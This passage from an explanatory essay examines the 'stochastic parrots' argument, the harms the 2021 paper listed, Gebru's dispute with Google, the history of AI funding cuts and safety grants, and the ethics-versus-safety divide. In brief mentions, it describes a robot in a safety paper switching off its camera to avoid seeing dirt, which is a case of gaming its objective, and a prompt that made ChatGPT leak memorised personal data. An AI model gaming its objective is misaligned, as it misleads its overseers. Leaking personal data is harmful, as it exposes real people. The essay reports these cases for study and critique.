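Bender and Koller's remarks on translation show how hard their claim is to test. Some programs had learned to translate between two languages using separate collections of text in each, without any translated examples. Bender and Koller wrote that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. A sceptic can treat any success this way, and Michael warned that always doing so would rule out all evidence. He still valued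 the thought experiment for drawing attention to what B knows and the octopus doesn't.

The claim is also narrower than people often assume. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from captioned photographs, labelled answers or records of how people react. Developers now train chatbots on images, on people's ratings of answers and on whether generated code runs correctly. Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't cover most of the chatbots people used in 2026.

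### What the parrot lacks

"Stochastic" means governed by chance. In their 2021 paper, Bender and colleagues called a language model a stochastic parrot because it stitches together sequences of words from its training data according to how likely they are to combine, "without any reference to meaning". They wrote that the resulting text is not grounded in an intent to communicate, a model of the world or a model of the reader's state of mind.

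Researchers can test for a model of the world by looking inside a network. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. In 2022 they reported that the network's internal numbers encoded where the pieces stood, and that changing those numbers changed the moves it predicted. Othello is far simpler than the world, but the experiment shows that a network can learn a model of the system that produces a sequence just by predicting the sequence. There is no agreed test for an intent to communicate, so the evidence on that part of the claim has changed little since 2021.

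### The harms one by one

Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that training one translation model had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. David Patterson and colleagues, mostly at Google, later put the model's emissions at about 3 tonnes, but they also estimated 552 tonnes for GPT-3. The worry about larger models was justified, even though the example was badly wrong. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

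A model uses the same power whether or not it understands anything, but whether that use is worthwhile depends on what models can do. In the podcast episode *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru describes the environmental damage done by data centres and argues that they aren't really necessary. Someone who finds the models useful could accept her account of the damage but reject her conclusion. Better models do not settle a question of fairness that the 2021 paper also raised. It asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100, to bear the environmental harm of English models when nobody was building comparable ones for their own language, Dhivehi.

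Bender and colleagues cited an estimate that a tiny gain in translation quality, 0.1 points on a standard scale, cost $150,000 in computing. They feared that such prices would shut most researchers out. This harm also doesn't depend on whether models understand language. Two years later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Researchers without that much money can now download capable models and study them, but only a few companies and governments can afford to build the largest.

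A huge collection of web text is not a fair sample of humanity. OpenAI chose GPT-2's training pages by following links from Reddit, where 67 per cent of American users were men and 64 per cent were under 30. Google's researchers cleaned another collection by deleting every page that contained any of about 400 words, most of them about sex, which probably removed many pages written by and for gay people. Even a machine that understood every sentence could learn prejudice from such data, as people do from what they read.

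Developers have since made overt abuse much rarer by training models on human feedback. Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that this had not removed subtler prejudice. Models that described African Americans favourably when asked about them still matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. Bender and colleagues also doubted that even large companies could retrain models often enough to keep up with social change. This was too pessimistic, since companies now release new models several times a year and chatbots can search the web.

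"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" advised researchers to collect only as much data as they could afford to document. Most of the industry did the opposite, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's training data. In 2023 investigators at Stanford found more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse through LAION-5B, a public list of links to some five billion pictures that developers had used to train image generators. Since August 2025 European law has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The case for documenting training data is equally strong whether or not a model understands it.

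Models can memorise personal details and leak them. Bender and colleagues separated this risk from the parrot argument, noting that it "doesn't hinge on seeming coherence". They added that larger models leaked more. In 2023 researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce memorised text, including a real person's contact details, by telling it to repeat the word "poem" forever.

**Deliberate misuse.** Someone who wants to fill an extremist message board or sell term papers needs plausible text and doesn't care whether the machine understands it. This harm grows as models improve. Generated term papers are now common, but there is still little evidence that generated text has drawn many people into extremism.

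**Misleading fluency.** Readers assume that somebody meant what a text says and will take responsibility for it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". The harm came from a fluent mistake, and the software's lack of understanding matters here only as a reason to expect such mistakes. A correct translation would have hurt nobody even if the software understood nothing, and a machine that did understand could still mislead people by lying.

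Chatbots make fewer mistakes than they did in 2021, but people rely on them far more, and lawyers have submitted precedents invented by chatbots in hundreds of court cases. Bender has gone further than the paper did. In a lecture reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. She may have meant that predicting text does not aim at truth, which was a fair description of GPT-3. But developers now also train models on whether their answers are correct, and chance can't explain the millions of lines of valid proof that models have produced.

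**Wasted research.** Unlike the other harms, this one depends directly on the claim that language models cannot understand language. If they never could, then researchers who kept enlarging them to beat tests of understanding had been "led down the garden path" and had neglected better approaches. This complaint has held up worst, since larger models, with further training, now translate, write software and prove theorems. The paper's defenders can still argue that spending the same money elsewhere would have taught linguists more about language, though nobody can test this.

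### The dispute at Google

Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Google's AI ethics team when they worked on the paper. In November 2020 managers told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had objected and why, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, and criticised an email she had sent to colleagues about the company's treatment of women and minorities. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

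Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline instead of two weeks, and that they had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues of Gebru replied that the company rarely enforced the two-week rule. In February 2021 Google fired Mitchell, saying she had copied confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. She had reportedly been searching her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru, and said she had been trying to raise concerns about race and gender.

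Dean's complaint about efficiency has some support in Patterson's recalculation, which Dean co-authored. The published paper discusses smaller models and ways to save energy, though the draft may have left some of this out. According to its acknowledgments, the paper had seven authors, some of whom "were required by their employer to remove their names". Mitchell appears as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Dean's public objections were all about the harms and the review process, not whether language models understand. Yet the dispute made the paper famous three months before its presentation, and the phrase that spread from it was "stochastic parrots".

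### The phrase and its authors in 2026

Many people now use "stochastic parrot" as a verdict on AI in general. The journalist Dan Kagan-Kans complained in late 2025 that, because of this idea, much of the intellectual left considered questions about AI's present and future abilities "settled". After the Riemann proof, Aaronson mentioned the parrots in his headline to make fun of the critics.

The authors reject that use. In March 2026 Margaret Mitchell published *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, in which she described the phrase as a warning against inferring intelligence from fluent language. Bender answered common misconceptions in "Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions". According to AInauten's *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on “Stochastic Parrots”*, she told IEEE Spectrum in June that the phrase applied only to language models that generate text and was not an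 insult.

They are right about scope, since the 2021 paper defines the parrot as a language model and doesn't mention chess programs or face recognition. Mitchell is also right about fluency, but her warning doesn't apply to the Riemann proof, which mathematicians accepted because software had checked every step, not because it read well. The paper itself, rather than its critics, linked parrots to weak abilities, since it relies on Bender and Koller, who had set a limit on what any pure language model could do and were wrong about arithmetic.

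Another reason Bender rejects "AI is a stochastic parrot" is that she doesn't think "AI" names any one thing. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) traces the term to a 1955 funding proposal and calls it marketing from the start. People apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and match faces. She argues that these are separate systems, each built for its own purpose, and that a common name creates the illusion of one machine that can learn anything.

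If Bender is right, "AI cannot reason" and "AI is dangerous" are badly formed claims until somebody names a system. Critics and promoters should both name the system they mean. Her description of separate systems is out of date, though, because a single language model can now translate, write code, answer questions about photographs and work on proofs. A loose term can also be useful, as "medicine" is, even though it covers many substances. Bender herself still needs a word for what she opposes. In August 2026 she urged readers to leave the "middle ground" for "firm 'AI' resistance", with "AI" in quotation marks (Bender, 2026).

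Others have kept the phrase but dropped the low opinion of what models can do. Riley (2026), in *In defense of stochastic parrots*, argues that language models are parrots, that millions of people find them useful, and that this usefulness makes them dangerous, above all in schools. He originally wrote that the description need not be "derogatory", but changed the word after Bender and Mitchell objected that he had mischaracterised their argument.

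Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who had defended the paper for years, stopped using the parrot metaphor for systems of cooperating agents, which he had called "stochastic flocks". In Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks*, he explained that he did so partly because audiences stopped listening when they heard it. Bender replied that the hostility to the metaphor was "not unrelated to misogyny" and asked him to consider the privilege that let him walk away from it. He agreed about the misogyny. He held that expert criticism of language models had never depended on their being useless, so critics need not deny that agents write working code. That is true of most of the harms in the 2021 paper, but not of its complaint about wasted research.

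In October 2026, Salvaggio went through the parrot passage line by line in *🎯🦜*. He had the most trouble with the claim about the reader's state of mind, since companies tune their models to please an imagined reader. He defined a parrot as a system that produces fluent text "with no informed intention" and operates without accountability. The original paper also raises accountability, in a footnote that suggests telling real communicative intent from its imitation by asking whether the system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces. Its authors returned to accountability in their 2023 reply to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development.

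A court can make someone answerable for a model's output, which no improvement in the model's abilities can do. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal heard a case against Air Canada from a man whose questions about refunds for bereaved travellers the airline's chatbot had answered incorrectly. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him.

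## How each kind of criticism affected research funding

People who follow AI often believe that doubts about feasibility have cut research budgets, especially in the 1970s, and that warnings of harm have raised them. Some good evidence supports each belief, but governments and donors also changed their spending for other reasons. The money that warnings brought in for safety and ethics has always been small compared with what companies spend on building AI.

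### Machine translation in 1966

Machine translation is the best case for the first belief. For about ten years, the US Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid for programs to translate foreign texts, mostly Russian science. They then asked for an independent committee to advise them, and the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in 1964. One member was Anthony Oettinger, whose disillusionment Dreyfus had cited. In *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text without a human editor and that none was likely to do so soon.

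The committee had strong evidence that machine translation worked poorly. People who read unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21 per cent slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. One program put "onion/bow" in a list of plants because the Russian word *luk* means both, so the reader had to choose. But the committee did not claim that machine translation was limited in principle. It printed the opinion of Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible.

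ALPAC's other main argument, unrelated to feasibility, was that the government did not need more translation. About 500 translators were looking for work through the US Employment Service in Washington, which had no request for a full-time translator. Even a fairly good program would have had to compete with translators who were cheap and easy to find.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial federal funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and recalls that being interested in the subject became almost shameful. Nelson (1967) wrote in *Science* that only a few American institutions still had projects and that the bloom was "off the rose". Hutchins also shows that the decline began before the report. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's ended in 1964. Georgetown's project, which ALPAC singled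 out for criticism, received no funding after 1963. Two other projects continued for several years after the report.

ALPAC wanted research on language to continue. Its chairman recommended spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. He made this recommendation separately because some officials feared that the report on its own would end such research as well. The recommended amount was higher than past spending, which ALPAC put at some $20 million over ten years, or $2 million a year. Hutchins thinks the ten-year total was nearer $12 or $13 million, since ALPAC's figure included computer equipment and other items. ALPAC's doubts led to funding cuts, but the field was already shrinking, and the cuts went further than the critics had advised.

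### *Perceptrons* and neural networks

Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* has a similar reputation for having ended research on neural networks. The simplest case of what they proved takes a few lines. A perceptron with two inputs, each 0 or 1, multiplies them by weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold θ. Suppose it should output 1 when exactly one input is 1:

1. When both inputs are 0, the sum is 0 and the output should be 0, so θ ≥ 0.
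2. When only one input is 1, the output should be 1, so *w*₁ > θ and *w*₂ > θ.
3. Then *w*₁ + *w*₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, so the output is also 1 when both inputs are 1, which is wrong.

No choice of weights works, although a network with a second layer can do the task easily.

Funding for neural networks became scarce around 1969, the year Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* appeared. But the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed people on both sides, found in 1996 that many researchers had left the field before the book came out, partly because nobody had a good way to train more than one layer. Frank Rosenblatt, the best-known advocate of perceptrons, died in a boating accident in 1971. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had been funding symbolic AI on a large scale since the early 1960s, and Minsky's laboratory was among the main recipients, so he and Papert were competing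 with the people they criticised. Their proofs are still valid, but readers should have been more sceptical of their guess that larger networks would prove sterile.

The book may have shifted funding from one method to another, but it did not reduce the total. Critics who argue that one method is limited usually have another to recommend, and in this case they were already working on it.

### The Lighthill report

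In Britain the Science Research Council, the main source of money for university science, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI. He did not work on AI, and he described his survey as the view of a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), in *Lighthill Report*, printed the survey with comments by four other scientists. Lighthill divided the field into three categories:

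- Category A, advanced automation, aims to replace people at particular tasks, such as reading printed characters or working out the structure of a chemical.
- Category C, the computer-based study of the central nervous system, uses programs as models to compare with findings from psychology and neurobiology.
- Category B is a bridge between the other two. Its researchers build what Lighthill called robots, meaning machines or programs that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job, for example by stacking blocks on a table.

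He thought that categories A and C had made respectable progress, though less than people had hoped, but that category B had failed, and that without it AI was just two separate subjects. He expected it to lose prestige, after which "a diminution of funding will ultimately follow". Because he was writing for the body that controlled the funding, his forecast was likely to help cause that reduction.

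Lighthill blamed much of the failure on the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of ways to combine facts as a program acquires more of them. Suppose a program tries every possible group of its facts to find one that solves a problem. Each fact is either in a group or not, so *n* facts form 2ⁿ groups. A computer that checks a million groups a second needs about one second for 20 facts, nearly 13 days for 40, and more than 36,000 years for 60. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more facts in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

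Lighthill argued that programs could avoid the combinatorial explosion only if people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Chess programs, for instance, played like good club players because people had programmed in rules for judging a position. A program that could solve many kinds of problems seemed to him "as remote as ever". He refused to speculate about anything after 2000, so he was saying that such a program would not come soon, not that it was impossible.

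McCarthy, in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, answered that Lighthill's three categories left out AI's main subject, which is how animals or machines can represent information and solve problems. He wrote that playing chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, had made a similar point in his comment on Lighthill's survey and proposed that B stand for basic research. McCarthy added that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" normally meant a device for reducing it.

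Lighthill had also pointed out that conventional engineers could already land aircraft automatically. McCarthy replied that their systems relied on radio signals and a clear runway, and that AI would be needed to land on a dirt strip that might have cows on it. He also criticized some of his colleagues, complaining of a "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without explaining how the program works.

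McCarthy was right about the categories, because research on how to represent knowledge fits neither A nor C. Lighthill admitted that such research had produced widely used programming languages. McCarthy's reply on the combinatorial explosion was weaker, because researchers had known about the problem for twenty years without solving it. He had bet £250 that a program would play much better chess by 1978, and he lost.

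McCarthy and Lighthill also debated at the Royal Institution in London. McCarthy (1990) recalled telling Lighthill, an expert on fluids, that scientists had studied turbulence for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence. The BBC left the exchange out of its broadcast, which McCarthy regretted because he thought it would have shown viewers how readily Lighthill gave up on a science.

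### Who wanted the Lighthill report

Lighthill's survey was supposed to be independent, but the historian Jon Agar examined Lighthill's papers and found that the Science Research Council had given the report some initial direction (Agar, 2020, *What is science for?*). Agar also found that Lighthill had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, a principle that leaves little room for category B.

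The council had reasons for wanting a sceptical report. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, writes that the council was worried about unfulfilled promises and that the two main British centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, both wanted expensive American computers. Researchers at Edinburgh were also quarrelling over administrative duties and access to equipment. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, writes in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh. In a 1982 letter that Agar cites, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish while Michie "moved to the sidelines".

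British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after the report, according to Bushell. It recovered in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a plan worth about £350 million for computing in general. The government started the programme after Japan announced a project to build intelligent computers.

If the council already wanted to spend less, the report may have been its justification for the cut rather than the cause. The first belief would still be partly right, since one of the council's own worries was that AI was not delivering what its researchers had promised. But the price of computers and the quarrels at Edinburgh would have been problems even if everyone had expected AI to succeed.

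### The Mansfield Amendment and ARPA

American AI depended on funding from ARPA, which was renamed DARPA in 1972. In the 1960s the agency gave large sums to a few laboratories and asked for few specific results. The National Academies' *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* traces the end of this arrangement to 1969. That year AI became a separate programme within ARPA's computing office, and the office's new director had to justify it. Congress also passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" use for a specific military function. Haigh says Congress put such a restriction on ARPA in 1973.

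During the Vietnam War, many Americans feared that the military had too much power over universities, and Congress acted on that fear by passing the Mansfield Amendment. Supporters of the amendment did not need to doubt that machines could think. It is therefore a case where a harm argument restricted funding for AI, although the harm came from military patronage rather than from intelligent machines.

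Doubts about feasibility also contributed to ARPA's cuts, which Technology's Stories links to promises that the pioneers of AI could not keep. After Lighthill's report, the Pentagon set up its own panel, which raised some of the same questions, and DARPA moved money from robots to work with a military purpose. The Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots, suffered most. But according to the National Academies, the money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford "did not cease or even diminish much". Researchers there had to write more reports and show more results.

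DARPA's clearest cut was in speech recognition. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years to programs that could understand continuous speech. Its computing director wanted a vocabulary of 10,000 words, but his advisers persuaded him to settle for 1,000. A Carnegie Mellon program called HARPY at least came close to the targets and may have beaten them. But nobody had agreed in advance how to run the tests, and some managers judged the whole programme a failure. DARPA dropped the second five years it had planned. Weizenbaum had warned against this research, but DARPA ended it because of the disputed test results. The agency returned to speech recognition in 1984, this time with agreed tests.

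DARPA was spending much more on AI by 1988, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus called symbolic AI a degenerating research programme. In 1983 it had announced the Strategic Computing Program, which was to cost $1 billion over ten years and produce, among other things, a vehicle that could drive itself. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The increase came from a military plan with specific applications, and the money went to companies as well as universities.

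### Whether there was a first AI winter

Haigh disputes the many accounts that call 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter and blame Lighthill for it. He cites membership figures from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society for computer scientists. Its AI group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The group grew by about 19 per cent a year before Lighthill's report and about 23 per cent a year after it. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50 per cent between 1969 and 1978, when one member in eleven belonged to the AI group. Haigh also found that the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

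Membership in the ACM's group measures interest, which can grow while grants shrink, since students could join without any research money. Haigh accepts that a few famous laboratories may have suffered, and he suggests that their leaders' memories shaped the later story because those leaders gave the speeches and wrote the memoirs. His figures still show that the field did not collapse. Together with the National Academies' account of the leading laboratories, they make "winter" a poor description of American AI in the 1970s. The term is more accurate for Britain and most accurate for machine translation.

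Haigh does think a real winter began in the late 1980s. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott described a worst case in which the Strategic Computing Program collapsed, start-ups failed and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the words "artificial intelligence". According to Haigh's lecture *Artificial Intelligence: The History of a Brand*, all of this had happened by 1989.

Critics had little to do with that collapse. Companies had sold expensive computers built for Lisp, the programming language of symbolic AI, until customers switched to cheaper general-purpose workstations. Many businesses had also bought expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists, and found that a small change in knowledge or practice could make them useless. Parnas and Dreyfus had both criticised this kind of program, but customers learned about its faults by using it.

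### Money that followed warnings

The second belief closely fits the first large round of grants for AI safety. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and Elon Musk recommended it that August, saying AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In January 2015 Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new charity concerned with catastrophic risks. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, added about $1.2 million.

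Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the largest donor in the field. In 2023, Stephen McAleese added up its published grants and counted about $336 million for AI safety. Other donors funded work on fairness, accountability and the public interest.

| Year | Who paid | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | $30 million over three years | OpenAI, then a non-profit |
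| 2017 | Omidyar Network, Reid Hoffman, Knight Foundation and others | $27 million | Ethics and governance of AI, mainly at MIT and Harvard |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55 million | A policy centre at Georgetown University |
| 2019 | National Science Foundation and Amazon | Up to $20 million, half from each | Research on fairness in AI |
| 2021 | Ford and MacArthur foundations and others | $3.7 million | The institute Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google |
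| 2023 | British government | £100 million | The taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute |
| 2023 | Ten American foundations | Over $200 million | AI in the public interest |
| 2024 | US Congress | Up to $10 million | The American AI Safety Institute |
| 2024 | Canadian government | C$50 million over five years | The Canadian AI Safety Institute |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million | Technical research on AI safety |
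| 2025 | Ten American foundations, as Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Giving the public more say over AI |

Some of these gifts are clearly linked to warnings. Open Philanthropy gave the risk of catastrophe as the reason for its grants, and foundations supported Gebru because of her criticism. But Moskovitz and Tuna already had a fortune to give away and had decided to look for neglected problems, so the warnings may have affected where their money went more than how much they gave.

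The British government announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April 2023, a month after an open letter called for a pause in AI development, but ministers wanted the taskforce to build up national expertise and encourage the use of large models. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak made safety its main task only in the following months, as more experts warned of extinction. ChatGPT's success would probably have led the government to spend money on AI anyway, but the warnings changed what it spent the money on.

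Amazon announced its share of the fairness programme in March 2019, about two months after Raji and Buolamwini reported errors in the company's face analysis program. Amazon may have wanted to repair its reputation, recruit researchers or improve its products, but the timing is not enough to tell which.

Research on AI harms can also lose funding when a government stops sharing the concern, even without proof that the warnings were wrong. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation began cancelling grants on diversity and misinformation, subjects close to much of the research in AI ethics. The British AI Safety Institute had become the AI Security Institute that February, and in June its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

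### Compared with spending on AI itself

In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta spent about $400 billion on data centres and other capital equipment, much of it for AI. Early in 2026 they planned to spend roughly $650 billion that year. Humanity AI's $500 million comes to $100 million a year, which the four companies spent in a little over two hours of 2025. If all governments and foundations together gave $500 million a year for safety and ethics, that would be about an eighth of 1 per cent of what the four companies spent in 2025. The comparison leaves out AI companies' own safety teams, whose full cost outsiders do not know.

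These figures also bear on the first belief. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun have argued for years against relying on language models alone, while investment kept growing. Haigh's *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, contrasts twentieth-century AI, which depended on governments, with today's, which depends on investors. Lighthill had to convince one research council that was already doubtful, whereas a sceptic today would have to convince thousands of investors, many of whom care about sales and not about whether the product understands anything. Investors could still cut spending if they doubted that AI would be profitable, since a company may be unable to charge enough for a machine that works.

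### Companies that grew out of warnings

Warnings also brought money to the companies that build AI. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, said in 2011 that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century". He and Demis Hassabis had met their early investor Peter Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute helped run.

OpenAI is even more closely linked to such warnings. In February 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May he told Musk in an email that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and several others announced OpenAI in December with pledges of $1 billion, though donations came to only about $130 million. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky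 had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had perhaps done more than anyone to speed up AGI, though Yudkowsky had hoped to do the opposite.

Anthropic got much of its early money from people who feared AI. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, saying they wanted to put safety first. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had co-written a well-known list of safety problems in 2016. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led the first investment round, which raised $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to work on catastrophic risks, led the second, which raised $580 million in 2022.

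Haigh is suspicious of such motives. He writes that the heads of today's AI companies justify their work by citing the danger that AI will fall into the wrong hands. He treats the 2023 statement on extinction, which many of them signed, as criti-hype. Such a warning supports the belief that AI matters more than anything else, which helps a company that sells it.

Legg and Altman expressed their fears about AI before they had anything to sell, and Altman's email to Musk was private. This is evidence against the idea that the founders invented their fears to sell a product. The same email also shows a second motive, to beat Google. Ambition and the hope of profit probably mattered too, and sincere fear does not rule them out.

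Fear explains the later investment much less well. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019, after OpenAI had set up a company that could pay returns to investors, and promised billions more in 2023. Microsoft wanted products and customers for its data centres. Neural networks had also been improving rapidly since 2012, so somebody would probably have built large language models anyway. Altman assumed this in his argument to Musk. If he was right, the warnings mainly affected who built the systems and how early. Otherwise, people who wanted to prevent a disaster helped fund the technology they thought could cause it.

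### Industry money and its critics

Technology companies also fund some of the researchers who study the harm those companies do. In a 2021 paper, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies with the tobacco industry, which had funded scientists to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. They examined computer scientists at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, and found that more than half of the AI ethics professors whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

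The charge also applies to AI safety. Moskovitz, who funds much of the field, invested in Anthropic. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later co-founded Anthropic. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped start a fund of about $10 million for outside research on the safety of the kind of model they build.

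Researchers sometimes criticize the companies that fund them. Gebru worked at Microsoft's research division when she and Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, which exposed errors in Microsoft's own program. Google, by contrast, tried to keep its employees' names off the "stochastic parrots" paper, which criticized the company's technology. University professors with company grants have more freedom than employees, but they may avoid subjects that could jeopardize their next grant, and such self-censorship leaves no record.

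Companies may also fund researchers who already agree with them, in which case the money would affect whose work gets done without changing anyone's mind. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero measured the combined effect of selection and influence in tobacco research by comparing 106 review articles on passive smoking. They found that 94 per cent of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. The Abdallas showed that industry money reaches many researchers in AI ethics, which is a much weaker finding. To match the evidence on tobacco, someone would have to compare what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the same AI systems.

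## How AI ethics and AI safety became separate communities

Researchers in AI ethics and AI safety both want companies to build AI more carefully, and critics accuse both of depending on industry money. Yet Scott Aaronson, who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on safety at OpenAI, said that autumn that he had learned the two communities "despise each other". Until recently, he had thought the two names meant more or less the same thing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, called Aaronson's description overly pointed but truer than one might wish.

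### Where each community came from

AI safety developed largely outside computer science departments. Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, Bostrom started the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and many early arguments appeared on the forum LessWrong rather than in journals. The first researchers relied on philosophy, mathematics and thought experiments like the paperclip machine. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with turning these early arguments into a technical programme. Dario Amodei and his co-authors imagined a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because nobody told it to avoid damage, or switches off its camera so that it sees no dirt. They also asked how such a robot could learn without dangerous experiments, cope with unfamiliar buildings,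 and behave well when its owner had little time to check its work.

Many recruits to AI safety came through effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. Some of its members are longtermists, who think the effects of today's actions on the distant future matter enormously because so many people may live then. They therefore see preventing extinction as among the most valuable things anyone can do. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) records complaints from people in AI ethics that the safety side was better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential posts.

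AI ethics had more scattered beginnings. Peter Asaro, who teaches media studies at the New School, describes it in Public Seminar as an amalgam. Philosophers had asked whether a computer could make moral decisions, and software engineers had warned against trusting unstable programs with human lives. Companies published well over 100 sets of AI principles, which Asaro regards as an attempt to avoid binding regulation. Other researchers, including computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists, studied how algorithms discriminate, often by auditing products already in use. Their work came to define the field. Their annual conference on fairness, accountability and transparency began in 2018, and *Gender Shades* was among its first papers.

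The terms "AI ethics" and "AI safety" took time to acquire distinct meanings. When Google was negotiating to buy DeepMind in 2013, DeepMind's founders insisted on an ethics board, and Bostrom reportedly joined it. Asaro infers that the board dealt mainly with machines escaping human control. He finds this focus ironic because Google made its money by using personal data to target advertisements.

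The two communities tend to explain the same failure differently. Suppose a hiring program rejects most women because it learned to predict an employer's past choices. A safety researcher would probably say that the engineers gave the program the wrong objective, and would try to specify a better one. An ethics researcher would ask why the employer had hired so few women, who profits from the program and whether rejected applicants can appeal.

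### The documents of 2023

The quarrel became widely known through the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, which has more than 31,000 signatures. The letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It combined the worries of both communities, asking whether people should let machines spread propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs, and whether to develop minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its alphabetical list of supporting research begins with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

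Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote that paper, objected within days. They agreed with some of the recommendations but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They accused the signatories of ignoring three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the spread of synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

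| Demand | Pause letter | Gebru and colleagues' reply |
|---|---|---|
| A six-month halt to training beyond GPT-4 | Yes | No |
| Ways to identify synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Companies answerable for what their systems do | Yes | Yes |
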